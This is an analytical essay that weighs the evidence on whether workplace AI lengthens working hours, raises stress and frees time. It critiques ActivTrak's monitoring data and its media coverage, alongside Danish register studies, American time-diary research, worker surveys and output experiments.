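The two gaps, eight minutes and 90, don't show that AI's effect grew, because they come from different comparisons. The older figure is the difference between everyone who used AI and everyone who didn't, among 218,900 employees of all kinds. The October study covers far fewer people, all of them knowledge workers, and sorts the users by how much they use AI. The mix of people who don't use AI has probably changed too. In 2022 it included nearly everyone, even people with long hours and demanding jobs. As AI spreads, the remaining non-users may increasingly be people who work part-time or do little at a computer. The gap would then widen even if AI had no effect on anybody's hours.

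ActivTrak published a third result in between. In July, *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) used the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays". Employees who had built AI into their daily work had an average workday of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for those who used it for separate tasks. Both are shorter than the 7.6 hours of the non-users in October. But Altemus gave no workday for non-users, so her article can't show that AI users had shorter days than people without AI. The comparison was again between different people, so it doesn't justify the causal word "drives" either. In its press release on the same data, ActivTrak said more cautiously that deep use "may correlate" with efficiency.

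ActivTrak probably measured the workday differently in July. AI users averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time, which would leave very little of a seven-hour day for lunch and other gaps. In the main sample, lunch and other gaps took up more than two hours. ActivTrak warned readers of the July release not to compare that release's figures with those in other reports. Within eight months, the company had announced a shorter day for employees in general, a shorter day for the most advanced AI users and a longer day for AI users, but it had not published one data series covering all three groups.

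### Danish records

Independent researchers have used better methods to look for changes in working hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about AI use to official employment records in Denmark. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and the monthly records ran through December 2024.

They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change rather than how much they differ. Suppose chatbot adopters go from working 37 hours a week to 37.5, while non-adopters go from 35 to 35.5. Adopters still work two hours more, but both groups gained half an hour, so the estimated effect of adoption is zero. ActivTrak's October comparison would show only the two-hour gap.

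Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on recorded hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. Their estimates rule out changes larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, which is about nine minutes a day in a standard Danish week of 37 hours. The gap in ActivTrak's October study is between 11% and 20% of the non-users' workday. The earlier eight-minute gap is less than 2%, so the Danish result can't exclude an effect of that size.

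*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the paper, also found no effect among intensive users, early adopters and workers who reported large benefits, so light use alone doesn't explain the result. In the first version, from 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated an average time saving of 3%. If workers had taken all of that time off, their hours should have fallen by more than the estimates allow.

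The study's main weakness is its measure of hours. Official records of this kind generally reflect the hours an employer reports and pays for. If a salaried employee starts answering email at ten in the evening or finishing work at three, her recorded hours may stay the same. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents became common in offices.

### American time diaries

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which people record how they spent a day. Diaries can include unpaid evening work, which payroll records tend to miss. People in occupations with greater exposure to AI worked longer and had less leisure, especially leisure away from screens. The pattern appeared both after ChatGPT's release and with earlier kinds of AI. Emory Business' *Artificial Intelligence and the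 Extended Workday* (2025) puts the effect at 3.5 more hours of work a week for someone who moves to a job with high exposure. Over five days, that is 42 minutes a day, not far below the smallest gap in ActivTrak's October study.

Jiang and colleagues propose three reasons why AI may lengthen the working day. AI can make an hour of work more valuable, so both employer and employee gain from adding another. It can also help employers monitor what people do and tie pay more closely to effort, which rewards longer hours. Finally, it may weaken workers' alternatives, so they accept conditions they would once have refused. They add in the abstract that the effect is stronger where competition leaves workers with little bargaining power, and that the gains then often go to firms or consumers.

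Everyone in ActivTrak's data works for an employer that uses monitoring software. If monitoring lengthens the working day, comparing AI users with non-users at those companies will miss that effect, because both groups are monitored.

But exposure measures how far AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, not whether people use it, so an accountant may count as highly exposed without ever having opened a chatbot. Occupations also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Financial analysts, for example, may have worked longer hours than shop workers before AI arrived. Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT's release helps, but the diaries cover only about a year after it, when offices were still adjusting to the end of the pandemic.

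### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies may be right, because the Danish one measured the paid hours of people who used chatbots, while the American one measured all working time in occupations that AI could affect. Institutions may also explain part of the difference. Collective agreements cover most Danish employees, so a company there can't easily lengthen the paid week when work gets faster. Jiang and colleagues found the strongest effects where workers have little bargaining power.

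The Danish study is more convincing on the narrower question of whether using a chatbot lengthens the working day, because it identifies who used the tools and compares changes in their hours with changes among similar workers. The American study is a reason not to rely on payroll data alone, because such data would miss additional unpaid work.

In newer research, some AI users say they work less. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users in professional occupations estimated that AI had cut their working time by about 2.8%, and those in administrative occupations estimated 1.9%. In a 40-hour week, that is about 67 and 46 minutes, far less than a day off. People in manual and service jobs reported the smallest reductions.

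Seniority may affect who gets to go home earlier. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that most ordinary workers don't share their bosses' experience of a shorter day. A manager who finishes early can often leave, while an employee with fixed hours has to stay however quickly she has worked.

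## Whether stress rose: burnout, focus and mental fatigue

An eight-hour day can be more exhausting than a nine-hour one, so we can't tell from figures on working time whether AI has made work more stressful. Much of the coverage treated the answer as known. Burleigh wrote in her headline that AI was "straining workloads" and used a section heading about "AI brain fry" and burnout. She didn't mention that ActivTrak had found a lower risk of burnout than two years earlier.

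ActivTrak published these figures for the main sample. The 2023 figure for burnout is calculated from the 22% fall that the company reported.

| Share of employees | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy utilisation | 66% | 75% |
| Overutilised | 12% | 7% |
| Underutilised | 22% | 18% |
| At risk of burnout | About 6.4% | 5% |
| At risk of disengagement | 19% | 23% |

Burnout risk fell by about 1.4 percentage points, or one employee in 70. The healthy share rose more, and steadily. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak* reports that this share was 70% in the previous edition, which had data up to the end of 2024. AI users also spent 9% more days in the healthy range than non-users. If non-users were in that range on 70 days out of 100, users were in it on about 76.

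### How ActivTrak calculates burnout risk

ActivTrak calculates burnout risk from hours alone. It counts people as at risk if they are overutilised for more than 75% of the year. Under the default settings, overutilised means at least 8 hours 24 minutes of productive time a day. Altemus, in *Benchmark Your Workforce*, describes overutilised employees as people who work long hours, "skip breaks and carry heavy workloads", but neither breaks nor workload affects the classification.

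Ruth and Daniel are hypothetical employees whose employer uses the default goal. Ruth handles complaints for an insurer and has six and a half productive hours a day. Customers shout at her, she sleeps badly and she dreads Mondays. Daniel writes software for 8 hours 45 minutes a day, nearly every day, because he enjoys it. ActivTrak would class Ruth as healthy and Daniel as at risk of burnout.

The 5% can also leave out people who have worked long hours. If Ruth worked nine productive hours a day for eight months and then cut back to six because she was worn out, ActivTrak would not include her, because she would have been overutilised for only two-thirds of the year.

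Altemus advises customers to compare themselves with the 5% by setting their dashboard to the last 365 days and checking how many employees are overutilised. But the dashboard compares each person's average with the goal, while the report counts how much of the year a person was above the range. Someone who works nine productive hours on four days a week and five hours on the fifth averages 8 hours 12 minutes, which is healthy on the dashboard. If ActivTrak counts by days, the same person is overutilised 80% of the time and therefore at risk of burnout in the report.

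The results also depend on the goals employers set. In the location sample, people who worked only remotely had the most productive time, at 7 hours 1 minute a day, but overutilisation was most common among those who worked only in an office, at 32%. Office workers' hours may vary more from person to person, or their employers may set lower goals.

Changes in the default settings could have produced part of the trend. Many older accounts started with a goal of six hours instead of seven. *Workload Balance*, an ActivTrak help page for customers, gives the older margin as 20%, while another of the company's pages gives 30%. Under either margin, a person with eight productive hours was overutilised and a person with five was healthy. Under the newer defaults, the person with eight hours is healthy and the person with five is underutilised. Even if nobody's day had changed, burnout risk would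 have fallen and disengagement risk would have risen as customers with the newer settings joined the sample.

Most of the rise in disengagement risk came between 2024 and 2025, which fits this explanation. But the overall share of underutilised employees fell, even though the newer defaults should have pushed it up. ActivTrak hasn't said whether it used each customer's own goals or a common set, so the effect could be large or negligible.

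### Disengagement and unused capacity

ActivTrak calculates the risk of disengagement by applying the same 75% rule to underutilised employees. The company reads the rise from 19% to 23% as a sign of unused capacity, and describes these people as "chronically under-challenged". In a guide for customers, ActivTrak says that when people have too little to do, their motivation dips and their work feels less meaningful. That may well be true of some of them, but the software doesn't measure motivation or how meaningful people find their work.

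The label "at risk of disengagement" can be misleading. ActivTrak applies it to 64% of employees in education, compared with 14% in insurance. People who work in schools and colleges spend much of the day away from a computer, which is a more likely reason for the high figure than widespread boredom.

It is also odd that 23% of employees were at risk when only 18% were underutilised. If 18% is the share underutilised on an average day, the people at risk would account for nearly all of it, since 75% of 23% is more than 17%. Everyone else could have had only about two underutilised days a year.

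The figures are easier to reconcile if ActivTrak calculated the 18% from each person's yearly average. Someone who works 5.5 productive hours on four days a week and 7 on the fifth averages 5 hours 48 minutes, just inside the healthy range, but is underutilised on 80% of days. Many of the people "at risk" may therefore be only a few minutes a day short of the threshold.

ActivTrak writes that as overload decreases, "freed-up capacity is not automatically redirected toward higher-value work" and drifts towards disengagement. This interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the same report's chapter on AI, where the company writes that there is "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time".

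Both statements can be true if something other than AI freed the capacity. Companies may have hired more people or had fewer orders, which would leave some employees with less to do. But ActivTrak's data would look the same if AI saved employees time and their employers gave them no other work. So the rise in disengagement risk could be the evidence that ActivTrak says is missing.

ActivTrak could check this by comparing disengagement risk between people who adopted AI and people who didn't, but it published only the combined figure. AI users had more healthy days, which is weak evidence that AI didn't leave them with too little to do. It is equally weak evidence that AI protects people from burnout, because people with full-time desk jobs are more likely both to use AI and to come close to seven productive hours a day.

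Altemus published more detailed figures in July. The healthy share was 69.2% among non-users, 75% among people who used AI regularly for separate tasks and 69.4% among the 2% of employees who had built it into their daily work. The share was nearly the same for non-users and this last group, which she took as a strong signal that deep use brings efficiency "rather than burnout and workload expansion".

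Farris (2026), ActivTrak's chief executive, drew a less favorable lesson from the same data. In *ActivTrak CEO*, Farris stressed that the share of people in the healthy range drops by about five percentage points when they move from moderate to deep use, and advised companies not to push everyone into deep use. Neither source reported how many of the deepest users were above the healthy range and how many were below it. Since that group's workday was only 6 hours 46 minutes, many were probably below it, working short hours rather than overloaded.

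### Two falls of 9%

ActivTrak published two measures of concentration that both fell 9%, and coverage often mixed them up. One is the average length of a focus session, a stretch of work without switching tasks or collaborating. The other is AI users' total daily focus time. The figures marked as calculated are derived from ActivTrak's other numbers.

| Measure | Group | Before | After | Change |
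|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average focus session | Main sample, 2023 to 2025 | 14 min 23 s | 13 min 7 s | −9% |
| Daily focus time | AI users | About 4 h 16 min (calculated) | About 3 h 53 min (calculated) | −23 min, or −9% |
| Daily focus time | Non-users | Not given | Not given | Almost none |
| Daily focus time | Main sample, 2023 to 2025 | About 4 h 15 min (calculated) | About 4 h 11 min (calculated) | −4 min, or −2% |
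| Focus time as a share of screen time | Main sample, 2023 to 2025 | 63% | 60% | −3 points |

Employees in general had nearly as much focus time as before, divided into about 19 sessions a day instead of 18. Focus fell as a share of screen time mostly because people spent more time on other work, especially meetings, chat and multitasking. In its press release, ActivTrak (2026) correctly reported that focus time had fallen "to a three-year low", but the drop was four minutes.

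AI users lost 23 minutes of focus time, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only four minutes in the average. Eighty percent of employees used AI in 2025. If each of them had lost 23 minutes since 2023 while nobody else changed, the average would have fallen by about 18 minutes. A likely explanation is that ActivTrak compared users' focus time before and after they adopted AI. Those already using it in 2023 would then have had their loss before the period began. New users made up another 27% of employees, and a loss of 23 minutes for each of them would lower the average by about six minutes, which is close to the actual fall.

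Burleigh used the figure for session length, which covers everyone, but presented it as a result of adopting AI. She wrote that employees had to "sacrifice deep-thinking time" to make room for longer routine tasks. Landymore used the figure for AI users and added that focus time stayed the same for non-users, which is the comparison readers need. Small reported a 9% fall in focused work without saying whose. Schawbel (2026), in *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, also wrote that "focused deep work fell by 9%" and did not mention non-users.

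IT Brief New Zealand reported that AI users averaged "23 fewer minutes of focused time per day", which readers could mistake for a gap between users and non-users instead of a change over time. In a blog post, ActivTrak mistakenly described the difference between AI users and non-users as a difference in session length, although the report gives it for total focus time. ActivTrak also put burnout risk at 22% in the post, but that figure was the size of the fall, not the level of risk.

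In ActivTrak's October study, as reported by Tech Times UK, focus sessions were roughly three to four times as long as the 13 minutes in the March report. The company must have measured sessions differently, so the October figures can't show whether concentration improved or worsened after March.

### Whether less focus time means worse work

The comparison with non-users makes the 23 minutes better evidence about AI than the increases in email and chat, for which ActivTrak published no such comparison. But people may have adopted AI just as their jobs were becoming more fragmented, for example after a promotion.

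Part of the fall may also come from the software counting quick switches between applications as multitasking. Suppose an analyst is writing a report, asks ChatGPT about a figure and checks the answer on a government website, all within a minute. If her employer classes all three as productive, she loses at least three minutes of recorded focus time, even though she was thinking about the same question. Seven such checks a day would reduce her recorded focus time by 21 minutes, almost the whole fall among AI users.

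Less focus time can also mean that a task needs less concentration. If a chatbot writes a first draft that used to take two hours, the person who corrects it may need only 40 minutes of focus. ActivTrak similarly suggests that AI may be "absorbing the cognitive load that focus time used to carry". If so, the decline would be a benefit, but elsewhere the company warns that focus is "eroding".

Switching can be a concern even when every switch serves the same task, because the analyst has to remember where she was in the argument each time she returns to her report. If she checks the chatbot every few minutes, she may never think about the whole argument at once, and the report may be worse as a result. Testing this would require comparing the quality of the work or the number of mistakes, and ActivTrak recorded neither.

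### The "AI brain fry" study

Most of the evidence for strain in the coverage came from asking people how they felt. One widely quoted study, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers. Its researchers came from the University of California, Riverside, and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on matters including AI. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes the workers as employees of large companies.

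The researchers asked people who use AI whether they had ever become mentally tired from using or supervising AI tools more than their minds could handle. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% said yes. Those respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

Answers to this question can show that the experience exists, but not how much AI adds to stress overall. Someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who has one every day. The question also names AI as the cause, so people have to judge for themselves whether the tool, the deadline or poor sleep was to blame. Many office workers could probably also remember a day when email or meetings left them unable to think clearly.

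ITPro, a technology news site, puts the rate of the condition at 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. If managers decide how much AI their staff should use, they may underestimate a problem they rarely have themselves.

How people used AI also mattered. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting chatbot text, put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. This is plausible, because checking someone else's text for errors takes sustained attention. In the GoTo survey that Schawbel describes, 77% said that AI-generated work takes longer to review than work by people.

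But employees who supervise a lot of AI may also have harder jobs. Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team began the study partly because they had seen the problem in people considered "really high performers". Such people may have been tired before they supervised any AI. The same doubt applies to the finding that 34% of those with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Someone who already wants to leave may find every part of the job more draining, including working with AI.

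The study's result about using many tools concerns productivity rather than fatigue. Rogelberg and Burleigh both wrote that productivity "plummeted" among people who used four or more AI tools. Isarta's *Brain Fry*, a web article about the study, gives the averages for self-rated productivity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| AI tools used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One | 3.3 |
| Two | 3.8 |
| Three | 4.1 |
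| Four or more | 3.7 |

People using four or more tools rated their productivity 0.4 points lower than people using three did. Their ratings were well above those of people with one tool and almost level with those of people with two. The ratings compare different people, so they don't show that anyone became less productive by adding a fourth tool. A person may use four tools because none of them works well for the job.

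### Lower burnout and higher fatigue

The researchers distinguish brain fry from burnout, which is chronic stress at work that leads to exhaustion, negative feelings about the job and reduced effectiveness. According to Isarta, AI use did not predict more burnout. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, another of the researchers, said that brain fry "goes away" when people take a break.

When AI took over workers' repetitive tasks, their burnout was 15% lower, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, adds that these workers had no less mental fatigue than others but felt more connected to their colleagues. Burleigh cited the study in a passage about burnout without mentioning either result. On burnout, she relied instead on the Berkeley study, which warned that taking on more and more tasks could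 lead to it.

Burnout and mental fatigue can plausibly move in different directions. Suppose an accountant used to spend every afternoon copying figures from invoices, which was dull but easy. An AI tool now does the copying, and she spends the afternoon checking it for mistakes. She may resent her job less and still go home with a headache.

ActivTrak's measure would probably miss that headache. Rogelberg reports that many people with brain fry had to step away from their computers. If they stayed away for more than a few minutes, the software would stop recording and their productive hours would fall, moving them further from the range that ActivTrak associates with burnout. Fatigue could therefore have risen while measured burnout risk fell, but the fall in burnout risk is not evidence that fatigue rose.

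Davison (2026), in *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out*, reports that a UKG survey of 8,200 on-site workers in ten countries also found less burnout among those who use AI. UKG sells AI software for managing staff, so it has an interest in this result. Employers who can afford new tools may also offer better pay or steadier shifts, which could reduce burnout. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions linked Copilot to higher job satisfaction among its staff, but people can like their jobs more and still find them tiring.

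The polling company Gallup asked more directly what had changed since people began using AI at work. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort or collaboration. Unlike BCG, Gallup didn't word its question to assume that AI had tired anyone. People may not notice gradual changes, and work could still have become more demanding for a sizeable minority. But if AI had made work much more taxing for the typical user, more users would probably have noticed.

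## Where the saved time goes, and whether output rose

If AI speeds up some tasks and most people still work about as long as before, something else must be filling the time saved. Surveys that ask how much time AI saves often can't show what that is, because they ask about the reduction in how long a task takes. Time freed is the part of that reduction the worker can spend on something other than work.

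### From saved time to free time

Tomas, a hypothetical purchasing officer, works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them writing reports on suppliers. An AI tool cuts the writing time by 30%, to seven hours, but he needs an extra hour to check the results. The reports now take eight hours and all his old work takes 38, which leaves two hours he can use in several ways.

| What Tomas does | Hours at work | Output | Free time |
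|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home when he has finished | 38 | Same as before | Two hours |
| Keeps working at his usual pace | 40 | About 5% more | None |
| Stays, but takes longer breaks | 40 | Same as before | Two hours, spent at the office |

The 5% comes from dividing 40 by 38, and it assumes that Tomas does a little more of everything. If he spends both saved hours on reports, he writes 25% more of them, because he now needs only eight hours for what used to take ten. A manager who counts only reports will think he has become far more productive, although his productivity across the whole job has risen about 5%. If checking took three hours instead of one, he would have saved no time.

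### Who decides

Which row of the table Tomas ends up in depends a lot on his contract. If he is salaried, he earns the same whether he works 38 hours or 40, but his employer usually decides whether he may leave early. A manager who cares only about the reports may let him leave at three on Friday, but one who expects everybody at their desks until five won't, and Tomas then has to choose between doing more work and looking busy.

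An hourly worker who leaves two hours early in a 40-hour week loses 5% of her pay for that week. She would need a raise of about 5.3% to earn the same amount in 38 hours, so without one she has good reason to make the work last.

A self-employed translator who charges a fixed fee keeps the two hours and can rest or take on another client, whereas if she bills by the hour, her client gets the saving. Even with a fixed fee, she may not keep the benefit for long, because clients who know the work has become faster can ask for a lower price. Jiang and colleagues propose, among the reasons for longer hours, that each hour becomes more valuable and that workers are monitored more closely. The first also applies to self-employed people, while the second matters mainly for employees.

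Gans observes in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that workers sometimes enjoy productive tasks and voluntarily spend unpaid time on them. In his model, an hourly contract can set a minimum paid time for each task but can't stop people from exceeding it. Two jobs can therefore look identical on the payroll even though one takes more time.

### How work fills the saved time

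Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged, although they kept two-thirds with at most minor revisions. How much people edited had no consistent relationship with how much time they reported saving. Editing a draft heavily can still be quicker than starting from nothing, and even a nearly perfect draft may save little time on a short task.

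People may also take on more tasks. Jabra, which makes headsets and conference equipment, surveyed more than 6,000 knowledge workers. Of these, 85% said they were doing more of at least one type of work than a year before, and only 35% said any part of their work had shrunk (Tilo, 2026, *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*). Even routine execution, the slowest-growing category, had increased for 40%. Jabra concluded that workers spend the time AI saves on more decisions, responsibilities and collaboration.

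The figures Tilo reports don't fully support that conclusion. They compare this year with last year, and work can grow for many reasons in that time. Jabra also found that 64% of frequent AI users were collaborating more than they had a year earlier, compared with 25% of less frequent users, but people in busy, collaborative jobs may simply use AI more. Jabra also sells equipment for meetings, so it has an interest in concluding that meetings "increasingly" are the work.

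Employers can absorb the time by raising their targets. The ResumeTemplates.com poll behind the phrase "AI productivity trap" covered this. *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations* (In Business Phoenix) describes the sample as 1,250 full-time American workers in corporate jobs, surveyed in February 2026. AI use was required of 21%, and managers expected it of another 39%. Allwork.Space (2026) adds that nearly half said leaders directly mention AI when they assign extra responsibilities. These respondents were describing what their bosses told them, which is more specific than a general feeling of being busier.

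Colleagues can use up one another's saved time without meaning to, because an extra document may seem useful to the person who sends it. Suppose each member of a team of ten saves two hours a week and uses a little of that time to send the other nine one extra document. If each document takes 12 minutes to read, everyone spends 108 minutes a week reading the nine they receive, which is almost all the time they saved.

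Some of this extra material is also poor. In October 2026, the time-tracking company Hubstaff commissioned a poll of 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) reports that 53% of the AI users received AI-generated work from colleagues that needed substantial correction at least once a month. Forty-five percent spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work. An hour of this would halve the saving for someone in Tomas's position.

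Work can also move from specialists to other people. A marketing manager who used to ask the legal department for a contract may now draft one with a chatbot and send it to a lawyer for approval. The lawyer then spends perhaps half an hour checking the contract instead of an hour drafting it. The company saves ten minutes if the manager spent 20 minutes on the draft, but loses half an hour if she spent an hour on it. In either case, only the lawyer's saving would appear in the lawyer's own records.

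### The Berkeley study

The best description of these processes inside a company comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, the Berkeley researchers whose work much of the ActivTrak coverage cited. They studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* dates the study from April to December 2025 and reports that they observed work on site two days a week. ITPro reports that the company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but didn't require anyone to use them.

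Ye told Counts that they began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI increases or reduces work. She watched how people moved between tasks and joined in everyday conversations. In more than 40 interviews, she asked employees to go through their workflows with her, including work they wouldn't have attempted before, and to describe how they felt at the end of the day.

The researchers found that work had intensified in three ways:

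- Employees took on tasks that would once have belonged to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- They worked during former pauses, sending prompts over lunch, before meetings or in the evening.
- They kept several tasks going at once, for example by letting AI run in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Some ran multiple AI agents at the same time.

Many of the employees liked using AI at first. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. One employee told the researchers that you might expect to save time and work less, but "You just work the same amount or even more". *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the remark at greater length.

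Ye also describes how rising expectations can turn voluntary extra work into an obligation. An employee who started writing code for fun in May might find by November that her team depends on it.

Observation was a good way to detect work done during breaks and tasks taken over from other people. People surveyed about working through lunch may not count a prompt they typed while eating. ActivTrak's software would record the prompt, but not that it interrupted a break or that the task used to be someone else's.

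The study can't show how common the pattern is. Technology companies attract people who like trying new tools, and a firm with 200 employees may have looser job descriptions than a bank or a tax office. The researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison, so growth, deadlines or staff changes could have produced some of the extra work. ITPro's statement that the researchers followed the habits of 200 workers makes the evidence sound broader than it was, since they interviewed about 40.

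The accounts of the study contain no measurements of output, quality or hours either. Ye's warning that constant switching may impair judgment and increase errors over time is reasonable, but she and Ranganathan described the research as still in progress.

### What workers say about the time

Surveys can reach far more people, but most surveys about saved time have a sponsor with something to sell. The U.S. Census Bureau's survey is an exception. In March 2026, the bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. It published the answers in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*.

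*Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers by Zoom, which sells AI tools for meetings, and the polling firm Morning Consult. *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers An Hour A Day* (Allwork.Space, 2025) describes OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers at 100 organisations that use its products. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, funded by the Bank of Korea, used a representative survey of 5,512 Korean workers from May and June 2025.

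| Survey | Time saved | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Up to two hours in the week for 56%, three or more for 30%, none or extra time for 13% | Not reported |
| Zoom | At least 30 minutes a day for 76% of AI users, an hour or more for 43% | 70% said AI helps them step away from the screen |
| Hubstaff | At least an hour a week for 76% of those who saved time, four or more for 32% | 39% finished work earlier, 26% did more tasks, 15% said little changed |
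| OpenAI | 40 to 60 minutes a day | 75% could do tasks they couldn't do before |
| Bank of Korea | 3.8% of working time, or about 90 minutes in a 40-hour week | Mostly breaks and slack at work, according to the paper |

A rough calculation from the Census Bureau's survey answers suggests that recent AI users saved an average of about two hours a week, assuming that people who chose "more than four hours" saved six on average. The calculation is not the bureau's own, but it puts the typical recent user in the same position as Tomas. About 39% of American workers had used AI for their jobs that week, so the average over the whole workforce would be around 45 minutes.

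Zoom's and OpenAI's figures are much higher. Three-quarters of the AI users in Zoom's survey said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, or two and a half hours a week. Both companies benefit from reporting high figures, and part of the gap comes from the choice of respondents, since office workers and employees of OpenAI's customers have more use for AI than the average worker does.

The 80% that Royle cites said they would use time gained through AI for a break, not that they already do. Royle nevertheless writes that workers use the reclaimed time "for a real break, not more work". In the same survey, three-quarters of respondents said they eat lunch while working at their desks, so it seems unlikely that most people who use AI have already regained their lunch hour.

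Hubstaff asked people in its poll what they had done with the time they saved, and the most common answer was that they finished work earlier. Yet 46% of AI users said they were now expected to handle more, and only 5% said they were expected to handle less. The same person could give both answers if she finished her old tasks at three and then got new ones. "Finished work earlier" could also mean either leaving the office or meeting a deadline sooner. EconoTimes mentioned only the higher demands in its headline. Hubstaff did not weight its results to match the workforce.

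In the Korean survey, users' time savings had almost no correlation with changes in their output (0.008, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The paper's explanation is that many employees have a fixed amount to produce, so they work at a more relaxed pace when the work gets faster. This would put them in the third row of Tomas's table. People who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even if their output stayed the same.

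According to the paper's figures, breaks account for less of the saved time than its abstract suggests. Users' leisure time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, which is a third of the 90 minutes saved. The paper also does not explain why users saved 3.8% on average when professionals, the occupational group with the largest savings, saved only 2.8%.

The missing correlation also doesn't prove that AI left output unchanged. The survey counted time as saved when someone spent fewer hours on a task. A worker who used the gain to do more of the same task would report higher output but no fewer hours, so the survey would record no time saved.

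### Why people misjudge their own savings

All of these surveys depend on workers' guesses, which can be wrong even about whether AI saves time. In an experiment from February to June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced software developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, according to the summary of the research in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

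A slow task can feel quick if it takes less effort. Checking the news while waiting for a chatbot is more pleasant than spending the same ten minutes writing code. People may also remember the dull work they avoided better than the time they spent correcting mistakes, and someone who has just persuaded her employer to pay for a tool may want to believe it works.

In a 2026 METR survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR (2026) gives two reasons to doubt estimates this large. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, and an early look at what people had published suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

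A survey finding of "an hour a day" is therefore better evidence of how people feel about AI than of how much time they saved. AI may still save time. The developers in the first METR experiment were experts working on projects they knew well, with tools from early 2025.

### ActivTrak's evidence on output

The "productivity trap" argument begins with the premise that output has risen. ActivTrak (2026) supports it with a 5% increase in productive hours, but hours are an input, and economists usually measure labour productivity as output per hour. If employees had produced as much in 2025 as in 2023, the 5% increase in hours would mean their productivity had fallen by nearly 5%.

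The report also identifies a "sweet spot" for employees who spend 7% to 10% of their hours in AI tools. They had the highest productivity of any group, at 95%, but made up only 3% of users. Based on average screen time in 2025, this range is 29 to 42 minutes a day. ActivTrak suggests that most organisations haven't yet managed their staff towards it.

ActivTrak's glossary doesn't define "productivity" as a percentage. The closest term is productive efficiency, the share of screen time spent in productive applications, which was also 95% for the main sample as a whole. If the two figures measure the same thing, the best group was less than one percentage point above the average employee, or about four minutes less shopping or news in a seven-hour day at the screen.

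The measure would also be partly circular, because if an employer classes ChatGPT as productive, every minute spent there raises the productive share. A manager who told everyone to reach 7% could meet the target within a week without output rising.

The July analysis of 120,620 workers has a similar weakness. ActivTrak (2026) found that AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time and presented this as a correlation between AI use and "overall productive output". Altemus went further and wrote that the stable gap proved the efficiency gains were structural. But the gap would also be stable if the people who use AI had always spent slightly longer at their computers.

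ActivTrak sorted the users into three stages. At the first, people ask AI for information; at the second, they use it to draft and complete routine tasks; and at the third, they set goals and approve results. These descriptions are about how people work, but the criteria Altemus lists are about how often they use AI and how long they spend in it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every day could reach the third stage, while someone who gives an AI agent one instruction and collects a finished report in the afternoon could remain in the first.

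In her August commentary on this analysis, Farris recommended the second stage for most employees, and Altemus also called it a "sweet spot". This time the measure was healthy utilisation, which in the July release ranged from 4 to 9 productive hours a day. An employee's output can double or halve while their hours stay within that range. Farris warned that at the deepest stage the gains may stall and costs may exceed benefits, but the published analysis measured neither output nor costs. Her one example of the costs came from her own company, where employees were routinely using the most powerful AI model to rewrite customer emails.

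### Studies that measured output

Better evidence exists for a few occupations whose work is easy to count. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises research in which customer-support agents became 14–15% more productive on average with AI, and novices 34%. In field experiments with software developers, output rose by 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that these experiments covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and that the gain was concentrated among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

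These studies are good evidence that AI sometimes raises output. But they counted one kind of work in jobs where AI is particularly useful, so they don't show that an average office worker produces 26% more. Tomas can write 25% more reports while his total output rises only 5%. In the Copilot trial, which covered many kinds of office work, people finished hardly any more documents.

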